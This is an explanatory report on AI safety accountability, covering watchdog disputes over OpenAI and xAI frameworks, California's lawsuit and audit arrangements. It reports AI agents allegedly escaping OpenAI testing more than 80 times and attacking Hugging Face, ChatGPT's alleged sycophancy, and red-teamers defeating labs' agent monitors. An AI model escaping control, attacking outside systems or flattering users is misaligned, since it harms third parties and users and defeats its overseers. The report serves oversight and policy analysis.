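OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards that the framework requires at that level. Those safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its makers or sabotaging safety research. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their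 own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards are needed only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it said that the model had not shown such autonomy.

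If high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, outsiders can settle the claim from Altman's announcement. If autonomy is also necessary, the answer depends on a judgment by OpenAI's staff, based on tests the company calls proxies because it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project argued that these tests cannot prove the model lacks autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

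Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI did publish its interpretation, but at the same time as the model that benefited from it. A clarification months earlier would have been more convincing. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the charge remains an allegation.

#### xAI's coding model

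The Information reported in 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had violated its own safety policy within weeks of publishing it in August. According to company documents, xAI broke the policy's terms by releasing a model called Grok Code Fast 1. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had pointed out the violation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog and also criticized the laboratories' evaluation reports, accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly".

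The charge rests on xAI's own documents, so no one has to guess at a hidden test result. Comparing the policy with the model cannot show whether xAI was trying to avoid attention. The policy was still a voluntary promise when xAI released the model, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tests experimental models. The state says OpenAI had given assurances that it ran these tests under strict control, with constant oversight and in secure environments.

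California alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately removes or omits them during experiments. If so, testing ChatGPT's safeguards would not have shown a customer how OpenAI handled the models in its laboratory. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for. It says that about 700 agents took part in the roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face.

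The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, OpenAI had internal findings that contradicted its public assurances. If they missed the signs, the assurance of constant oversight was wrong, but OpenAI may have believed it. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which supports the second possibility. This helps OpenAI against a charge of concealment but makes its monitoring look worse.

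#### The 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This would be a striking internal finding, but so far the public has only the state's account, which lacks several details that affect how much the admission proves.

Whether OpenAI's description of its controls was reasonable depends partly on how many tests it ran. Eighty incidents in 1,000 tests would mean that OpenAI lost control in 8% of them, while 80 in ten million would be one in 125,000. Anthropic's evaluation had three incidents among 141,006 occasions of open internet access, or about one in 47,000. Even a low rate can be unacceptable if one incident could disable a hospital.

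It also matters what "lost control" means, since it could cover anything from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to an attack on another company. The dates may matter most. If OpenAI had recorded dozens of incidents before it assured the public about its controls, the case for deception would be strong. If it found most of them by searching old records after July, the count would be evidence of poor monitoring, but would reveal much less about what OpenAI knew when it made the claims.

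#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company takes misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Anthropic's incidents lend some support to the first point. But the fact that other laboratories have lost control of models does not show that OpenAI described its own controls accurately. In the statement as Barmann quotes it, Pusateri neither disputes the figure of 80 nor defends the earlier assurances.

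The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. California alleges in its complaint that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported the state's accusation that OpenAI withheld details of the "full universe of incidents" it knew about. In OpenAI's favor, Casar's office wrote in its letter that the company published a full technical report on August 26, isolated the model at the center of the incident and delayed its largest planned training run. OpenAI also announced stronger monitoring across its development work, according to Gizmodo. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can publish a detailed account of one well-known incident while saying little about dozens of others.

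In a newsletter on November 22, Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state made its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims it expects to support with evidence later, and no court has tested them yet.

### Other states' suits over ChatGPT

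A month before California sued, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The suits concern ChatGPT, which the public can use and test. The states allege that OpenAI designed it to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about the product's safety and not adequately disclosing known risks.

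OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls that August. These measures may make the current product safer, but the states' claim about known risks also depends on what OpenAI knew and told users about earlier versions.

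Examples of harmful conversations can't establish that knowledge. Even a very safe chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would produce some terrible answers. If one conversation in a million went badly wrong, there would be 1,000 such cases in a billion conversations. To show a gap, the states would need something like an internal estimate of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, dated before a public statement that it was safe.

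Florida, which sued in June, has come closer to alleging this. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings". If those warnings exist in writing, they may emerge in discovery.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update may become evidence in these cases. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the release of a model that turned out to be sycophantic. This would help the states show that OpenAI knew excessive agreeableness was a danger, but it would not support their allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, because OpenAI describes the behavior as a mistake that its tests missed.

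## Audits: a field experiment and the first reviews inside AI laboratories

An auditor with access to a company's internal records can compare them with its public claims without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to be lenient. The strongest evidence on how much this arrangement affects audits comes from factories in India.

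### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of these factories hire and pay a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and wastewater pollution, and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards are strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, a firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification.

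*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system produced largely false information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. Technicians who made unannounced visits and measured the same pollutants in the same places found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit.

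The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. Under the new arrangement, they assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Technicians re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

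Re-checking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that technicians re-check at least one of them is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives and not just from more honest auditors.

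The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody re-checks the readings, a factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still win business, even with re-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

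#### How AI audits compare

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has done some of the work that comes closest so far to an audit of a laboratory's safety claims. Its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The table compares METR's most recent work at Anthropic with the two arrangements in Gujarat.

| | Usual audit in Gujarat | Reformed audit in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
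|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | METR, though Anthropic supplies free computing |
| Who re-checks the results | Usually nobody | Technicians, for 20% of readings | No announced arrangement |

METR's finances are closer to the reformed system than to the usual one, because it doesn't lose a fee if Anthropic dislikes a review. It could still lose its access to unreleased models, which it can't get elsewhere. METR says that several AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage.

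The Gujarat result may not transfer fully to AI. The technicians could re-measure the same chemical at the same outlet with the same equipment, but a second auditor cannot re-measure a claim such as "the risk is very low". Gujarat's regulator could also act on accurate readings by closing a factory or cutting off its electricity. An accurate audit of an AI laboratory might change much less if nobody acts on it.

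### METR's first reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare what the company knew with what it planned to publish. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in a version that included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public one.

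METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report arguing that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research and development. Anthropic had based the argument partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey. If 15 of 16 people say a model can't do a researcher's job and the other doesn't answer, reporting 16 out of 16 hides the possibility that one person disagreed.

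METR also thought the survey had too few participants and response options, and warned, based on its own research, that people answer such questions inaccurately. It wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. But evidence that emerged after the model's release led it to agree that the risk was very low. This included METR's own tests and a lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

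Anthropic had therefore reached its conclusion without adequate evidence, even though METR agreed with it. A reader who learned only that METR agreed would not know the evidence was inadequate. The FTC would treat such a claim harshly in an advertisement, because its policy requires a company to have evidence before making an objective claim. A risk report is not an advertisement, but people who rely on it have the same interest in knowing what the company had established when it published.

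METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after receiving its criticisms. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated the changes, and recommended that people read the original. Publishing the original sets a useful precedent, because if an auditor reports only on the corrected version, outsiders never learn what the company first got wrong. Even with the expected changes, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

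### A factor of two

METR had also objected in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By the autumn, this was the main question between METR and Anthropic.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The public wording was "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

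METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Readers of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic's research had not sped up by a factor of two, although the private report indicated that it might have.

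If the true speed-up were normally distributed around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a figure invented here for illustration, there would be a 44% chance that it exceeded two. The public wording could leave out a chance that large. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce the chance, but it still considered a speed-up above two plausible.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out its doubts, so this is a gap by omission. It is much smaller than the gap between Facebook's recall and its proactive rate. It became public only because Anthropic let an outsider read the private version, which most of the other companies in these cases never did.

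METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because a warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before the danger becomes serious.

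#### What METR measured

METR published its own estimate on the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on data about unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

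METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic's August statement was false, even apart from the two months between them. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its past progress, while Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would go without AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of that increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made progress

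2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic could therefore have been right that AI had not doubled its speed, even if its progress had doubled. But the threshold in its safety policy is based on a comparison with past progress, so METR's measure is closer to what the policy asks.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, the company had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

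An audit can also put an alarming internal number in context. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If someone had leaked that result, it would have looked damning beside "not yet by a factor of 2". METR treated it as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. The two figures also measure different things. A researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the model to train.

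### What Anthropic let METR publish

The terms of METR's reviews changed considerably during the autumn. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication altogether. The November assessment team had much better access.

| | October review | November assessment |
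|---|---|---|
| What METR could examine | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review that Anthropic could have vetoed appeared without redactions. The reviewers say they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions. METR's assessment had better terms but lost most of its best evidence to redaction, probably because METR had learned far more sensitive information. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to an auditor's independence, since a report may have none simply because the auditor saw nothing sensitive.

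A veto can do harm even if the company never visibly uses it. When no review appears, readers can't tell whether the company blocked one or nobody wrote one, as with Dye's silent sellers. A company could largely solve this problem by announcing each review when the work begins.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment and used its free tokens mostly to analyze data. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic provided measurements from several stages of training, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But it could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The assessment therefore depends on the accuracy of Anthropic's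 records and on what its staff told METR.

#### The reasons for redacting

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic described its redactions in November as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

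That reason is serious because, in Ding's model, a rival that learns a laboratory is ahead may speed up its own research, and a detailed account of how Anthropic had doubled its pace could help others do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Nor could the redactions remove all the risk Ding describes, since rivals can learn from METR's headline finding alone that Anthropic is moving faster.

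METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Such disclosures prevent a company from quietly removing a bad result, because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR noted that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

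Mowshowitz, the commentator who writes as thezvi, noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its progress. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. If legislators obtained the full text and kept it confidential, they could check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

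Reviews of this kind can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pace of a laboratory's research may be a more valuable commercial secret than the information in that assessment.

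### Proposals for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. This scale would help readers, because "METR reviewed it" can now mean either that METR read one document or that it spent eleven weeks on interviews and data analysis. A company could still choose the lowest level and advertise that it had passed an audit, so it would have to state the level wherever it mentioned the result.

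In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier laboratory give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and that companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

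Continuous access could reveal when a company learned something, which is the hardest part of a gap to prove. An evaluator present in June would know whether a bad result was already circulating before the company made a reassuring statement in July. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that besides access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter.

#### Who chooses and pays

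The Gujarat experiment suggests that accreditation would achieve little by itself. The auditors there already had to meet technical standards and renew their certification, yet many filed false readings. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but competent ones still have an incentive to please the client.

In the closest AI equivalent to the reformed system, every laboratory would pay into a fund for audits, and an independent body would assign the auditors. Research on credit-rating agencies, which rate how likely borrowers are to repay, gives some further reason not to have clients pay their auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

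Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the audits. A partial substitute is to let someone other than the company's managers commission the audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the risk report, but thezvi noted that the trust had not requested one for the August edition.

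Re-checks may be the easiest part to copy. A second auditor could randomly pick factual claims from a risk report and trace each one back to the company's records. If 10 of 100 claims were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one were wrong, like the miscounted survey answer, the sample would include it only 20% of the time, so sampling is better at detecting widespread carelessness than an isolated mistake.

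Auditors can also test a safeguard directly. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A similar test that sent forbidden questions through every channel might have exposed Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters months earlier.

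#### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

Cost is a fairly weak objection for the largest laboratories. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of work for one person. If auditors did that much work on four kinds of risk at each of nine laboratories, twice a year, they would need about 40 full-time staff. At an assumed $500,000 per person, this would cost $20 million a year. METR alone raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Audits that tried to detect deliberate deception would need more people, and even basic audits would burden smaller developers more.

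It may be harder to find 40 people who understand frontier models well enough and don't depend on a laboratory for their careers. Even if auditors are scarce, laboratories should still accept simpler checks. A METR researcher has argued that reviewing a company's test plans or placing one observer inside it takes far less labor than running a full evaluation, and that laboratories could do much more to support outside scrutiny.

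The concern about secrecy is better founded, because every auditor with access to a laboratory's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. This risk is a reason for auditors to work on the laboratory's own equipment, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, though this makes them more dependent on the company.

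#### Capture

An auditor can also become too close to the company it audits. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence and adequate staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some laboratory staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

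Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't cover friendships or the hope of a future job. METR's record is some evidence against capture, since it rejected the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's risk ratings and challenged the wording of another report. But both times METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion about risk. Anthropic may have been right, or METR may give the company the benefit of the doubt on the most important question, and METR's published reviews aren't enough to tell which. An audit of the same evidence by people without those ties would be a better test.

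Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't expel a government supervisor for writing an unwelcome report, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The auditors in Gujarat became more truthful when the factories could no longer dismiss them. Anthropic has removed METR's financial reason to please the company, but it can still end the arrangement.

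## Disclosure rules: what they require and what they have changed

Unlike METR's arrangement with Anthropic, a disclosure law applies whether or not the company consents. Medical researchers have worked under such a law for about 25 years, and their published results changed sharply around the time it took effect.

### Registered heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Before publishing the results, researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where they had to name the main outcome.

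Naming the outcome matters because a large trial measures many things. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial tracks 20 independent outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40

Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data could report success for a useless drug 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% if they have to name the outcome beforehand. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome, so researchers who were free to switch outcomes might have presented almost half of the trials as successes.

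Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They doubt that tougher comparisons explain it, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000.

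Later trials also tended to have harder targets, such as preventing deaths rather than lowering blood pressure, but this probably explains little of the fall. Among the listed trials that measured deaths, heart attacks or similar events, roughly 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

A better reason for caution is that twelve of the later trials had received funding before Congress passed the law creating the registry in 1997. Their researchers therefore registered them partway through and may have chosen a main outcome years earlier. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes when they wrote up the results. The 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome.

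An AI vendor could register a test by naming the product version, the data and the measure before running it, but none of the main disclosure rules for AI requires this.

### Crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD. A company that files a false report can face prosecution, as Cruise did.

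NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes. The agency sensibly reasoned that its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when nothing has happened, and only one company has to report each crash. The agency expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319. When it sought comments on extending the order for three more years, most of the 14 responses supported the extension but proposed changes, and NHTSA kept the order as it was.

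The order requires companies to give the government facts about individual crashes, but not their own safety calculations. In a letter, Senator Markey's office points out that NHTSA does not make companies submit their public safety statistics for independent checking, and asks the agency to demand the data and methods behind them. NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. That description is fair, but the order still leaves each company free to choose the figures it advertises.

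The public sees less than NHTSA does. Electrek found that Tesla had redacted the description of what happened in 99.9% of its driver-assistance crash reports, along with the software version, claiming both were confidential business information. Without the description, a reader can't tell whether the Tesla ran a red light or another driver hit it from behind. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of their descriptions, which makes it hard to argue that such details are inherently secret.

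Redactions are nevertheless poor evidence of bad results. Tesla also hid the descriptions of all 17 crashes reported for its robotaxis, but later released them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault, though a few were worrying. Tesla had therefore withheld mostly favorable information, contrary to the unravelling argument.

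The reporting duty also depends on what a company learns. The five days start when it receives notice of a crash, so a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will have more to report, and may look less safe, than one that waits for customers to complain. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was investigating numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. Opening an investigation is not a finding that Tesla broke the rule, which would depend on when the company received notice.

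### Clinical decision software

In 2024, ONC, the federal office that sets certification rules for medical-records software, revised its requirements for tools that support clinical decisions (ONC, 2024). Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers must now provide detailed information about the predictive tools, including AI, that they supply as part of certified software. The office calls this information a "model card". The rule is aimed at tools like Epic's sepsis model, but it may not cover a tool that a hospital buys separately.

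A model card is the vendor's own summary for its customers. A hospital could learn much more from it than from a brochure, but a reader cannot tell whether the vendor left out a worse result.

The office has proposed removing even this requirement, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The proposal, which was not yet final in August 2026, would also remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

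The first reason is partly persuasive, because a nurse responding to an alert has no time to read a model card. But a hospital choosing between two products has time to read one, and in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, even partial information helped people avoid poor AI systems. Before proposing to scrap the cards, the office could have studied whether hospitals buy better tools when they have them.

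### Content moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation. A platform can meet this requirement without revealing recall, the share of violating posts that its software catches, which is the figure Facebook never published. Suppose the software removes 40 posts and the platform later restores one, while 961 hateful posts stay up. The platform could report an error rate of 2.5%, although the software caught only 39 of 1,000 hateful posts.

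The act's audits go further. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo one every year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. An auditor could therefore find an internal estimate of recall. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, as most factories in Gujarat did, and it may remove confidential information from the published report. The auditor judges compliance with the act and is not required to check the accuracy of the platform's press releases.

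### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out its main duties, which apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

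The framework works a little like clinical trial registration, because the company has to describe its danger thresholds before it tests the next model. But it is looser, because the company can change the thresholds after seeing the test results, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law also gives companies a reason to be vague. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A promise to test models for hacking skills "where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model once a month. The wording can matter a great deal, as in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project, in which the company called its own framework ambiguous.

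There is a reasonable case for leaving the details to companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that had named particular tests in 2025 might already be out of date. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better ones. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, accepts that the law holds developers to their own commitments but argues that transparency alone is not enough.

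#### Models that nobody outside can use

A model that a company uses only internally does not trigger the public report, however capable it is. An earlier version of the bill would have made the company publish its risk assessments for such models. The final law instead requires the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

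A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. The law limits this loophole by requiring the framework to describe how the company assesses internal risks, but the company still decides how often and how thoroughly to do so. It can therefore meet the reporting duty more easily with a shallow test that finds nothing than with a thorough one that finds a problem.

#### False statements and redactions

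SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A misleading statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. If a company says that its filters cover all traffic but has never checked, a court could find the claim unreasonable even if the company's staff believed it. Anthropic's February risk rating, which the company published before it knew about its missing filters, would be a harder case. A court would have to decide whether Anthropic should have checked the contractors' platforms.

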